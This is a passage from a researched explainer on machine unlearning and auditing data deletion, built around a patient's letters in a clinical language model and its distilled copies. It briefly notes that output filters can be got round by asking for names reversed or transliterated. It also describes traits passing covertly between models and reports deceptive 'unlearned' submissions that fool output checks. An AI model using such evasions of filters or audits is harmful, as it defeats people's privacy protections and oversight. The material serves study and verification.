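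The method records how the generator's responses changed during each deletion and discourages later updates from reversing those changes. Its advantage over ReTrack may not be reliable, because it is small compared with the variation across three runs. The records also contain noisy versions of the deleted pictures, so a company that promised to erase someone's photo would have to explain why it was keeping a noisy copy.

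A company that uses approximate unlearning should therefore retest old deletions after every new one. It should also retrain periodically, if it can, so that the damage doesn't keep building up.

### Filtering the outputs

CNIL accepts an output filter in place of retraining only if the company demonstrates that the filter is effective and that people can't circumvent it. The company also has to make sure the filter is in place wherever the model runs. If customers host the model themselves, the developer should give them a way to install one.

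The condition about circumvention is hard to meet, because a filter that looks for the patient's name may miss it if a user asks for the letters in reverse order or in another alphabet. Graßhoff and colleagues cite documented ways around such measures and doubt that the measures can be more than an emergency remedy.

CNIL prefers general rules to a blocklist, such as having software detect names in the output and replace them with pseudonyms. A dictation product can't replace every name, because the letter has to identify its patient, but the vendor could block any name that doesn't appear in the doctor's dictation. That rule would protect every patient in the training data without storing anyone's name, although it could still let through a diagnosis from that data.

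A blocklist can reveal the people on it even if nobody steals it. Somebody who suspects the patient attended the clinic could ask the system to draft letters about her and 20 invented people. If the system removes only her name, they learn that she probably asked for deletion, so her data was probably in the training set. The filter would also affect anyone else with the same name.

### Choosing a method

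| Method | When to choose it | What the company needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The model is cheap to train, or the data is too sensitive for anything weaker | The rest of the training data | The new model never used the deleted records |
| Retraining in batches | One run is expensive but affordable a few times a year | The rest of the data, and a filter while people wait | The same, but only after the next run |
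| Sharded training | The task is simple, the data is plentiful and requests are few | Shards and saved copies from the start | The same, if requests don't depend on the published models |
| Removable module | A data owner may withdraw a whole dataset | A separate module for each owner from the start | Exact removal of the owner's data, if no shared weights depend on it |
| Approximate unlearning | Retraining is impossible or too expensive | The data to forget and a sample of the rest | Usually nothing formal; information may remain in the weights |
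| Output filter | Retraining is disproportionate, or the person needs protection immediately | Control over every system that runs the model | Nothing about the weights; it blocks only the outputs it recognises |

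## Removing it from fine-tuned, compressed and distilled models

Even if the vendor repeats its fine-tuning without the patient's letters, the software firm still has the old model, and the hospitals are still running the student model that the firm distilled from it.

The surest remedy is to rebuild each derived model in order, starting from the corrected original. In the clinic's chain this would be cheap. Suppose the firm generates a billion tokens with the vendor's 8-billion-weight model and trains a 1-billion-weight student on them. Generation takes about two operations per weight per token and training takes about six, so the firm needs 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations to produce the text and 6 × 10¹⁸ to train on it. On the chip from the vendor's estimate, that would take about 25 hours and cost $50. Generation usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of training's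 efficiency, the total would be under $400.

The order of rebuilding is a bigger problem than the cost, because each company has to wait for the one before it. If the vendor refuses or has gone out of business, the companies downstream can't rebuild their models. Rebuilding large models is also expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to correct a derived model without rebuilding it, or to rebuild only part of it.

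### Fine-tuned and merged copies

Suppose the firm had also fine-tuned a copy of the vendor's model on cardiology letters. It might try to carry the vendor's correction over by simple arithmetic:

new copy = old copy + (corrected parent − old parent)

For a merged model, this can be exact. If a developer made the merged model as a plain weighted average, with the vendor's model weighted at 40%, then adding 40% of the difference between the vendor's new and old weights gives the same result as merging again with the new model. This holds only if nobody trained the merged model further.

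Applying the parent model's correction to a fine-tuned model only approximates fine-tuning the corrected parent. Each training step depended on the model's weights at that point, which came from the old parent, so starting from the corrected parent would have led to different steps. Attaching an adapter trained on the old parent to the corrected one is an approximation for the same reason.

Experiments with weight arithmetic give some idea of how well it might work. A common method, described in the survey *SoK* (2025), is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the material to forget, then subtract a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original. In theory this works when the material is unrelated to what the model should keep, or conflicts with it. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) calculated such a change by fine-tuning Phi-1.5, a small language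 model, on the first Harry Potter book, and then applied it to a related model. The correction carried over, but the model also got worse at the second Harry Potter book and, to a lesser extent, at a less similar text. The patient's letters closely resemble everyone else's, so subtracting their effect would probably damage the model's ability to write letters in general.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks*, propose correcting a whole family of models at once:

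1. Search the family tree for the earliest models that recognise the data to forget.
2. In those models, measure how much each weight matters to that data. The measure is Fisher information, which captures how far the model's predictions would shift if the weight changed.
3. In each descendant, measure how much each weight matters to the descendant's own training data.
4. Shrink the weights that matter much more to the data to forget than to the rest.

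This is very fast because each descendant can be updated without updating its parent first. In one test on image classifiers, researchers removed 10 of 200 categories. Retraining took 4,040 seconds to reach the last model they report, while their method took under five. The model no longer recognised any of the removed categories, but its accuracy on the remaining ones fell from 99.7% to 45.5%. Another type of classifier was still 98.5% accurate on the remaining categories.

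The method changes only the last layer, so the earlier layers keep whatever they learned. Jang and colleagues restored forgotten categories in most of the classifiers they tested, so a score of zero may not mean the information is gone.

Liu and colleagues also describe a version for models with separate owners. The parent model's owner publishes the importance scores, and the owners of derived models apply them. The firm would never need to see the patient's letters. But the design assumes every participant follows the procedure, and scores calculated from a single patient's letters might reveal something about her.

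### Compression can undo unlearning

The firm may want to compress the vendor's model so that it runs on a hospital's own computers. Quantisation does this by rounding each weight to one of a small number of permitted values:

stored weight = Δ × round(weight ÷ Δ), where Δ = largest weight ÷ (2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1)

N is the number of bits per weight, and the largest weight is the one with the greatest absolute value. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.7, Δ is 0.1. Suppose approximate unlearning moved one weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so compression undoes the change. With 8 bits, Δ is about 0.0055 and the two values stay distinct.

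Approximate unlearning tends to change weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that if rounding the weights during compression erases enough of those changes, the compressed unlearned model is effectively the same as the compressed original.

In 2024, a group led by a different Zhang from the one behind Stemma first drew attention to the fact that compression can restore unlearned knowledge. In a follow-up, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make a 7-billion-weight model unlearn a set of BBC news articles. On average, the unlearned models kept about 13% of the original's knowledge of the articles, but this rose to about 54% after 4-bit compression. Wang and colleagues found that unlearning often leaves the weights in a narrow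 region where the model seems to have forgotten, so a small change to the weights in almost any direction can bring the knowledge back.

The proposed remedy is to simulate the rounding during unlearning and change only the layers that matter most to the forgotten text. This helps, but not enough. When one standard method was combined with a term that protects the model's other knowledge, compression raised the score for word-for-word reproduction from 0.3 to 33.2. With the remedy, the score was still 21.8. Without the protective term, the score was only 1.3, but the model had also lost all the knowledge the test expected it to keep.

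Other methods seem to hold up better under compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit compression raised the reproduction score on the same articles by 4.69 points, to 5.79, and the score for knowledge of the articles by 9.43 points, to 28.80. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of forgotten data at 4 or 8 bits, though 4-bit compression made the model somewhat less capable overall. Whether forgotten data returns therefore depends on the unlearning method, and a developer should test the compressed version that customers will run.

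A model retrained without the letters doesn't have this problem, because rounding can't restore something the model never learned. The simplest fix for copies that are already compressed is to replace them with newly compressed copies of the corrected model. This requires no training, but many tools use a small sample of text to choose the rounding scale, and the vendor should make sure the sample doesn't include the patient's letters.

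### Fine-tuning can undo it too

An unlearned model can also recover what it lost when somebody fine-tunes it on harmless data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers use unlearning to remove some material, fine-tune the model on a separate dataset that doesn't contain it, and check whether it returns. If the developer had retrained the model without the material, the same fine-tuning shouldn't bring it back.

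*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that several groups have restored forgotten answers in language models by fine-tuning on data that contains none of them. It also describes work on image models in which training only on the retained data restored the forgotten categories for most unlearning methods. The retrained comparison model stayed robust to this training.

In *BLUR* (2025), fine-tuning on each of the harmless datasets brought back some of the forgotten material, and datasets that overlapped more with that material brought back more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes this to similar sentence structure in the fine-tuning data and the forgotten material. As a defence, it proposes paraphrasing the material before unlearning it.

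Clinic letters have much the same structure. If a hospital fine-tuned the model on its own letters after the vendor used approximate unlearning, it would be training on text that closely resembles the patient's letters. This normal use might recover her data without the hospital intending it. The risk may be lower than these results suggest, because the studies mostly removed whole topics or sets of facts, and a name that appeared in a few letters may leave less to recover.

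Unlearning can be made more durable. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that its method withstood ordinary fine-tuning better than two standard ones. The vendor still can't test fine-tuning on every dataset its customers might use.

### Retraining only part of a student

With sharded training, a company can delete a record by retraining only the part-model trained on it. Distillation normally removes this advantage, because the student model learns from answers produced by the whole teacher model. Every part of the student then depends on every part of the teacher, so changing one part of the teacher means retraining the entire student.

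Quan, Li and Montana (2025), in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation*, solve this by limiting which parts of the teacher can influence which parts of the student. Their method, PURGE, works like this:

1. Give each part of the student its own group of teacher parts. No teacher part belongs to two groups.
2. Split each student part's training data into as many chunks as it has teachers.
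3. Let the first teacher label the first chunk, the first two teachers together label the second, and so on. Save a copy of the student part before each chunk.
4. If a deletion changes the third teacher in a group, go back to the copy saved before the third chunk, relabel the data from there on, and resume training. Leave the other student parts alone.

If N is the number of student parts, c the number of teachers for each, and r the number of slices in each chunk, then compared with retraining the whole student,

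speed-up = N × (6c²r + 6c) ÷ (4c²r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3)

With 32 teacher parts and one slice per chunk, this gives:

| Student parts (N) | Teachers for each (c) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 32 |
| 8 | 4 | 10.7 |
| 1 | 32 | 1.5 |

The measured results were close to the formula. Quan and colleagues simulated 100 deletions, one after another, from a teacher trained on pictures of handwritten digits. With 32 student parts, updating the student was about 32 times as fast as retraining it, not counting the time to retrain the teacher and relabel the data. As with ordinary sharding, handling all 100 requests in one batch would remove nearly all the savings, since they would affect about 31 of the 32 parts.

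Restricting the teachers had little effect on accuracy. The student recognised 97.16% of the digits, compared with 97.08% for a sharded student that learned from the whole teacher. Adding teachers gradually was important. In a test on house-number photos with a single student part, PURGE was 0.18 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary sharded student, while learning from one teacher at a time was 7.35 points less accurate. On a harder set of photos in 100 categories, the teacher reached only 30.5% accuracy and the students 26–27%, so the method has not yet been shown to work for a model people would want to use.

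To use PURGE in the clinic's chain, the vendor and the firm would have had to agree on the groups before training. The vendor would also have had to let the firm query each part of its model separately, which a company that licenses a finished model has little reason to do. Sharding also works poorly for large language models, so PURGE is more useful as a demonstration that exact removal can extend through distillation than as a method the firm could adopt now.

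### Finding every part a record has reached

*IDSISA* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses distillation within a single sharded system. It puts records that people are likely to delete together in the same few shards. When a deletion forces some part-models to retrain, the unaffected ones act as their teachers, which recovers some of the accuracy that isolated training loses.

Training one part on another part's answers creates a new way for deleted data to persist. Suppose part B is trained on part A's answers, and somebody later asks to delete a record from A's shard. Retraining A isn't enough, because the record influenced the answers B learned from. If part C has since been trained on B's answers, C is affected as well.

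IDSISA keeps a dependency graph, with an arrow from each teacher to each part-model it has taught. To process a request, it starts with the part-models whose shards contain the data and follows the arrows to every part-model it can reach. It restores each of these to a copy saved before the data influenced it, then retrains them using only unaffected part-models as teachers. S K and colleagues prove that no deleted record then influences any part-model, however many requests came before.

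They measured how far requests spread in an image classifier with 10 parts, using a sequence of eight deletions that they designed to trigger long chains:

| Request | Parts containing the data | Parts retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 |

Five of the eight requests spread to additional parts, and two required retraining the whole system. Over the full sequence, the company would retrain 61 parts instead of 48, or 27% more. In another sequence, which alternated between deleting similar pictures and random ones, no request spread, but the random deletions affected nearly every part directly.

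To save time, S K and colleagues started each part in these runs from a model trained on the full dataset, so the starting weights already reflected the pictures the researchers later deleted. The runs are good evidence of how far a request can spread, but they don't demonstrate complete removal.

The same search would work on a chain of companies, with an arrow from the vendor's model to the firm's student and others to the hospitals' copies. But it finds only the models that somebody has recorded, and most lineage records are missing or incomplete. A part in IDSISA can also learn from unaffected neighbours while it retrains, but the firm's student has only one teacher, so the firm has to wait for the vendor.

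### When the student teaches the teacher

In some systems, the data's influence moves in both directions between models. *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation* (Ding, Huang and Wang, 2026) studies a server with a large model and a group of devices with small ones. In each round, the small models learn from the large model's outputs, and the large model then learns from theirs. If the server removes somebody's data from the large model only, the data's influence returns when that model next learns from the small ones.

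They describe this with the equation

r[t+1] = W · r[t]

Here r[t] lists how much of the deleted data's effect remains in each model after round t, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For each model, the table W gives the share of its own remaining effect that it keeps in a round and the share it takes on from each other model.

Take one teacher and one student. The server has just cleaned the teacher, so it is at 0, but the student is still at 0.6. If the teacher takes on 30% of the student's remaining effect, it is back at 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 after one round. Suppose the student also takes on 30% of the teacher's, and each model keeps 60% of its own:

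| Round | Teacher | Student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The total remaining effect shrinks by 10% a round, but the teacher gets worse for two rounds before it starts to improve. If each model instead kept 90% of its own effect, the total would grow by 20% a round. No model's effect can exceed 1, so the equation is realistic only while the remaining effect is small.

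Ding and colleagues call this growth factor the copy number. If it is below one, the remaining effect eventually dies out, and the server can leave some models uncorrected. Otherwise, the server has to correct every model that still has any of the effect, or block the outputs that carry it. Distillation can push the copy number above one because the teacher model keeps everything it passes on, whereas averaging the models' weights can't because it only redistributes the existing effect.

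HERD estimates W from the server's own records and picks the set of models that takes the least work to correct. The test used a 7-billion-weight teacher, 50 simulated devices and facts about invented authors. When the server corrected only the teacher after one device's owner asked for deletion, the teacher's score on the deleted facts rose by 4.7 points within ten rounds. With HERD, which corrected about 16 of the 52 places where the data could persist, it rose by 0.5. Compared with the strongest alternative, HERD left 18–52% less of the data's effect over time and took 6–12% of the work.

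The clinic's chain has no such regular exchange, but it would still form a loop if a hospital gave the vendor letters that the student model had drafted. Ding, Huang and Dong (2026), in *When Unlearning Fails*, describe a similar problem in AI agents that learn from their own activity. The deleted data has already shaped records that the system keeps, so even full retraining doesn't help, because the new model learns from those records. The vendor would have to search for text generated by its own model or one derived from it.

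### What a new student leaves behind

A student model learns only from its teacher's outputs, so if the vendor's model still contains the patient's data but no longer reveals it, a new student might not learn it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this idea by trying to remove Korean from a small model that knew both English and Korean. They trained another model on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate it until the two gave almost identical outputs. The bilingual model seemed to have unlearned Korean completely, but when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model that started from random weights and imitated the same outputs learned Korean at about the same rate as the English-only model.

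The English-only model was an ideal teacher that no company would have, so Lee and colleagues also applied three approximate unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled each result into a new student. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never been trained on Korean.

The software firm should therefore discard its old student and train a new one. Continuing to train the old student on the corrected teacher's outputs could correct its answers while leaving the old information in its weights. HERD corrects its students this way, and Ding and colleagues tested the students' answers but not how quickly they could relearn the old information.

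An option that takes less computing is to damage the unlearned model and then repair it. Lee and colleagues shrink the model's weights, mix in random noise, and train the result to imitate the undamaged version. More damage makes the removal more durable but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning the removed material as well as a model retrained on filtered data, and took 60–80% as much computing.

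The quality of the teacher limits what distillation can do. *DUET* (2026) distilled a model after very aggressive unlearning, and the student forgot poorly and lost general knowledge. If the vendor won't correct its model, the firm may be able to remove data while it distils. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026) did this with small image generators, and at most 1.25% of the students' images belonged to a category they were supposed to forget. But the method needs examples of what to forget, and the firm doesn't have the letters.

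Lee and colleagues say they aim to remove abilities, while privacy law aims to remove particular records. A student model can't learn Korean from a teacher model that never produces any. But it could still learn the patient's name if the teacher produced it even once in a billion tokens.

### Traits that pass without being mentioned

A student model sometimes picks up something that its training text never mentions, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that refers to owls and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy comes to favour owls too. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning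 in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this can happen whether the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities or only from the text the teacher writes.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture of the teacher and student, and found that the effect doesn't require them to share any of these. The firm's student may therefore still be affected, even though it normally starts from different weights. Cloud and colleagues' earlier attempts with unrelated models mostly failed, which suggested that the teacher and student had to start from the same weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary prose can carry a trait between different architectures, and that the earlier attempts may have failed because they used numbers.

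Still, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle, and tests it only with teachers and students from the same starting point. The effect also doesn't seem to build up over a chain of successive training rounds. In the closest earlier experiment that *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* describes, seven traits faded or held steady, and in the few runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

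These results are compatible with Lee and colleagues'. In the owl experiments, the teacher's preference is active and can slightly shift which numbers it writes. In the Korean experiment, unlearning had suppressed the ability in the teacher's outputs, and the student had to learn everything from those outputs. A broad preference is also much simpler than a language, so passing it on takes far less information.

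A patient's record differs from both because it is specific, and the vendor's model is unlikely to draw on it when writing about somebody else. The owl experiments don't test whether a student can learn one person's diagnosis from text that never mentions her. But they do show that searching the generated text for her name isn't enough to prove the student is free of her data. Her data is still more likely to reach the student through text that contains it.

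### Tests across several companies

All of these experiments took place under one team's control, and most used models far smaller than the ones companies sell:

| Study | Largest models | What the researchers removed | Who controlled the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Image classifiers | Whole categories | One team; a version for separate owners is only described |
| Quan and colleagues | Image classifiers | Training examples, in simulated requests | One team, for both teacher and student |
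| S K and colleagues | Image classifiers and small text classifiers | Categories, and smaller sets of records | One team, within one system |
| Wang and colleagues | Language models with up to 8 billion weights | News articles, books and invented authors | One team |
| Ding and colleagues | A 7-billion-weight teacher with 50 small students | Invented authors and planted errors | One server, which sees every exchange |
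| Lee and colleagues | Language models with up to 2 billion weights | A language, arithmetic skills and hazardous knowledge | One team |

The language models are about the size of those in the clinic's chain, so size is less of a concern than it would be for a leading chatbot. The bigger difference is that each team could inspect every model, keep every saved copy, and decide when to retrain, while the software firm can do none of this with the vendor's model. If the vendor sends a new version and says the patient's letters are gone, the firm will distil from it without having seen the letters or the training run.

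## Checking that the data is gone

Suppose the vendor tells the patient that its model no longer contains anything from her letters. She may want to check, and so may an auditor working for the clinic or the data protection regulator. Their access differs a lot:

| Who | What they can usually get |
|---|---|
| Patient | Copies of her own letters; the model's outputs, if somebody lets her use it |
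| Auditor | Whatever the vendor agrees to, perhaps token probabilities, the old and new models, and other patients' letters |
| Regulator | Anything the vendor holds, including weights, code and training logs, if it uses its legal powers |

*Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) distinguishes between testers who see only the released model's outputs or error scores, those who also have the model from before the deletion, and those who can inspect the weights and internal calculations. The patient will rarely see more than the outputs.

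The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes work in which the same model passed one check and failed another, and warns that companies could report only the results that suit them. The auditor or regulator should therefore choose the checks before the company runs any.

### Asking the model for the data

The patient can prompt the model with the opening of one of her letters as long as she has the letter and someone lets her use the model.

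If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, that is very strong evidence that it was trained on the passage. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) count this among the few sound ways to prove that a company trained on particular data, because a model not trained on the passage would almost never produce it. Reproducing a name or a common diagnosis is much weaker evidence.

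If someone tries to extract her data from a model and fails, she learns little about whether the model was trained on it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their strong membership test ranked as most likely to be in a model's training data, and 713 of them were. Extracting even the easiest of those 713 with a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

She should also try her prompts before the vendor changes the model. If the old model output her diagnosis and the new one doesn't, the vendor has changed something, though it may only have added an output filter. If the old model never output her diagnosis, its absence from the new model's answers isn't evidence of deletion.

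### Membership inference

Membership inference relies on subtler evidence, which is that a model usually has a lower error on text it trained on. In the simplest test, the tester measures the model's error on the patient's letter and infers that the letter was in the training data if the error is low enough. This requires the probability the model gives to each token, which many products don't show.

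A model can have a low error on a routine letter simply because the letter is easy to predict. The strongest tests correct for this by training reference models, some with the letter and some without it, and checking which group the real model resembles. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) points out that an auditor examining a single deployed model can't use this method.

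Many early results on detecting whether a language model was trained on a text looked better than they were. One benchmark compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017, which the models had probably seen, with articles from after 2023, which they couldn't have. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program with no access to any model could tell the two groups apart just by counting words, because the topics people write about had changed. It caught 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones.

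For a fairer comparison, the researchers took models partway through training and compared text each model had already seen with text from the same shuffled dataset that it hadn't reached yet. They tried six tests on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The scores ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, where 0.5 is chance. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tests caught between 0.6% and 2.5% of the training texts, about what guessing would achieve.

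*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found a somewhat stronger signal. The study ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using outside texts that matched the training texts in wording and, where possible, in quality and date. The best tests averaged 0.68 overall but only about 0.6 on text from pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Purpose-built collections of maths problems were much easier to detect, and the better tests scored up to 0.9 on them. Repetition doesn't explain this, because web pages that occurred about nine times in the training data were harder to detect than maths solutions that occurred once or twice. It is therefore hard to predict from these results how well a test would work on medical letters.

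When the researchers used training texts that didn't match the outside texts, scores changed by as much as 0.42, and some rose while others fell. An auditor who compared the patient's letters with letters from another clinic could therefore get a misleading result in either direction.

The vendor's model should be easier to test than a model fresh from pre-training, because the vendor trained it on a small dataset for three passes. In one of Hayes and colleagues' experiments, the score rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. If the vendor still has the other letters, the strong test would cost only about $2,000, for 128 reference models at $16 a run. But a verdict on one letter would be unreliable. For many of the training texts in the same study, the chance of a correct verdict was close to 50%, and training the model again with a different random seed could reverse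 the verdict.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often wrongly flag records that closely resemble a real training record. They describe an auditor who accuses a company in court and is discredited when the company demonstrates these errors. Two letters about the same operation could easily cause such a mistake. A test on the patient's letter could also overlook a paraphrased copy, because a lightly reworded text may keep sensitive information but no longer match the original (*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, 2026).

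Zhang, Das and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can put a reliable limit on a test's false-alarm rate for a large commercial model. To learn how often the test would wrongly flag a given letter, a tester would have to train the same model many times without that letter, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do so. The objection applies less to the vendor's model, because an auditor with the letters could retrain it cheaply.

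### Why a negative result can mean little

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should judge a test by the share of training records it detects at a very low false-alarm rate, because an average score doesn't show whether the test can identify any record with confidence. The detection and false-alarm rates also determine how strongly a negative result suggests that the data is gone.

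Suppose a test catches 10% of the letters that a model retains, and wrongly flags 1% of those it doesn't. Before the test, the patient thinks there is a 50% chance that the model retains her letter. In 200 cases like hers, the model would retain the letter in 100, and the test would miss 90 of these. It would correctly give a negative result in 99 of the other 100. So

chance of retention after a negative result = 90 ÷ (90 + 99) ≈ 48%

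The negative result has lowered the chance that the deletion failed from 50% to 48%. A positive result would have raised it to 10 ÷ (10 + 1), or 91%, so the test is useful for catching a failed deletion but nearly useless for confirming a successful one.

With the same 50% starting chance and 1% false-alarm rate, better tests would give these results:

| Share of retained letters caught | Chance of retention after a negative result | Chance of retention after a positive result |
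|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 48% | 91% |
| 50% | 34% | 98% |
| 90% | 9% | 99% |

The tests on Pythia belong near the top row.

Repeating a weak test lowers the chance only slowly. The patient would need 31 negative results from independent 10% tests to bring it below 5%. Tests on the same model are unlikely to be independent, since they mostly rely on the same token probabilities.

A positive result is less reliable when the records a test is looking for are rare. Gulati and Wunder calculate a test's reliability when there is one such record for every 100 others. At that ratio, the 10% test would be correct for only one in 11 of the letters it flagged.

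### Comparing with a retrained model

A membership score near 0.5 is supposed to mean that a model no longer retains the data. An auditor can check that assumption by training a model without the data and measuring its score.

Gulati and Wunder did this with two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 texts, then fine-tuned the base model again without 200 of them. The retrained models had never been fine-tuned on those 200 texts, so a sound test should have given a score near 0.5. On a dataset of book excerpts, the test gave 0.122 for Llama and 0.257 for Qwen. A score far below 0.5 is as bad as one far above it, because either lets someone tell the deleted texts from the comparison texts. The test would therefore have rejected a valid deletion.

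The comparison texts seem to have been the problem. The base models had probably seen the books behind the deleted texts during their original training, but not the books behind the comparison texts. When Gulati and Wunder used comparison texts from the same pool as the deleted ones, Qwen's score moved to 0.523. They tried this only on Qwen, and only after seeing the first result.

In their proposed audit, the auditor first runs the test on a retrained model and rejects the test if the average score is outside 0.45 to 0.55. The auditor then measures how far unlearning has moved the model towards the retrained one:

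shift = (error after unlearning − error before) ÷ (error after retraining − error before)

The errors below the line are always those on the deleted texts. If the original model's error on them is 1.0, the retrained model's is 2.0 and the unlearned model's is 1.6, the shift is 0.6. To pass, an unlearned model has to meet all of these conditions:

- Its membership score is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The shift is at least 0.5 for the deleted texts and no more than 0.2 in either direction for the texts the company kept.
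- Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is no more than 10% higher on kept texts and outside texts.

Gulati and Wunder applied the audit to three common unlearning methods, using only Llama and one dataset of scientific papers. None of the settings they tried passed. Some badly damaged models would have passed if the audit had used only the membership score.

A model that passes behaves like a retrained one by these measures, but traces of the data may remain in its weights. As Gulati and Wunder acknowledge, a company that can afford to retrain for a request could release the retrained model instead. The comparison is more useful to a company whose model is expensive to retrain, which could validate its unlearning method with a few retraining runs and then use the method for many requests.

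The vendor could also offer its own evidence by showing that the new model assigns the patient's letters a much lower probability than the old one did, while the probabilities of the other letters have barely changed. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) evaluated 11 unlearning methods on four criteria: whether a company could show such a gap, and whether the model forgot the data, kept its other knowledge and avoided revealing what it had forgotten. No method met all four.

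The proposed remedy is to train the model to widen the gap. This gives the company something clear to show, but a gap that the company has trained for is weaker evidence than one that appears as a side effect of deletion. The full method is also an output filter, because the original model still writes draft answers and the system discards those that seem to draw on the deleted data.

### Marks planted beforehand

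The clinic can make later checks more reliable by marking its letters before it shares them. Suppose it puts a random six-digit reference number on each one. After training, an auditor measures the model's error on the patient's letter with the real number, then with 999 other random numbers, and ranks the results from lowest to highest. If the model never saw the real number, it is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking, so

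chance of a false alarm ≤ k ÷ N

Here N is how many numbers the auditor compares, and k is the lowest position that counts as a match. If the auditor compares 1,000 numbers and accepts only the top 10, the chance of a false match is at most 1%. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend this kind of test because the limit holds without retraining any model, as long as the clinic chose the number at random and independently of the rest of the training data.

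To check a deletion, the auditor has to find the mark in the old model and then fail to find it in the new one. If the mark is only one number in one letter, it may be too faint to detect even in the old model, and then failing to find it in the new one isn't evidence that the data is gone.

A model can also pass a deletion check while the real data still influences it. Some schemes add artificial records to the training data that teach the model an unusual response to a trigger, then later check whether that response is gone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SMS* that approximate unlearning, which adjusts a model without fully retraining it, weakens artificial records much faster than real ones. These schemes work only if the company retrains the model, because retraining leaves out both kinds of record.

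Their own method, self-supervised model seeding, puts the mark inside the real record:

1. The user adds a secret "seed" to the record. In a picture, this could mean setting certain pixels to a fixed value.
2. The company trains the model on its normal task and, at the same time, on a second task that makes it learn the whole record, including the seed.
3. The user trains a small verifier to recognise the seed in the model's outputs.
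4. After the deletion, the verifier should no longer find it.

A larger seed is easier to verify but easier for the company to notice. The paper reports that the method works for exact and approximate unlearning on three datasets. But the method assumes that the company trains honestly and only later has a reason to cheat. It also can't help the patient, because nobody seeded her letters before the vendor used them.

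Marks are probably less useful further down the chain. The software firm's student model might learn her diagnosis from the vendor's outputs even if those outputs never included her reference number. Failing to find the number in the hospitals' copies would therefore be weak evidence that they contain nothing about her.

### Looking inside the model

A more basic weakness of output checks is that the company under audit controls the outputs. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) prepared submissions that only looked unlearned and put them through three output-based checks, including a membership test. The checks accepted 97.0% of them when the request was to remove a whole category of images, and 97.7% when it was to remove particular images.

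They propose checking the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity that an input produces in the layers before the output. The auditor runs the deleted images through the old and new models and measures four kinds of change:

- which units in the network respond most strongly;
- how far the image's representation has moved;
- whether different images are now its nearest neighbours;
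- whether it fits in less well with other images of its kind.

The auditor takes the same measurements on similar images that the company was supposed to keep. The submission passes only if the deleted images changed significantly more than the kept ones on at least two measures. Without the kept images for comparison, the check was right much less often, because any update to a model changes its representations somewhat.

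This check rejected 99.5% of deceptive submissions and accepted 98.9% of genuine ones when the request was to delete categories of images. For requests to delete particular images, the figures were 99.8% and 94.9%. It was worse at catching incomplete deletion. When the researchers removed only 75% of the requested images, the check still accepted 84.2% of submissions for categories and 64.7% for particular images.

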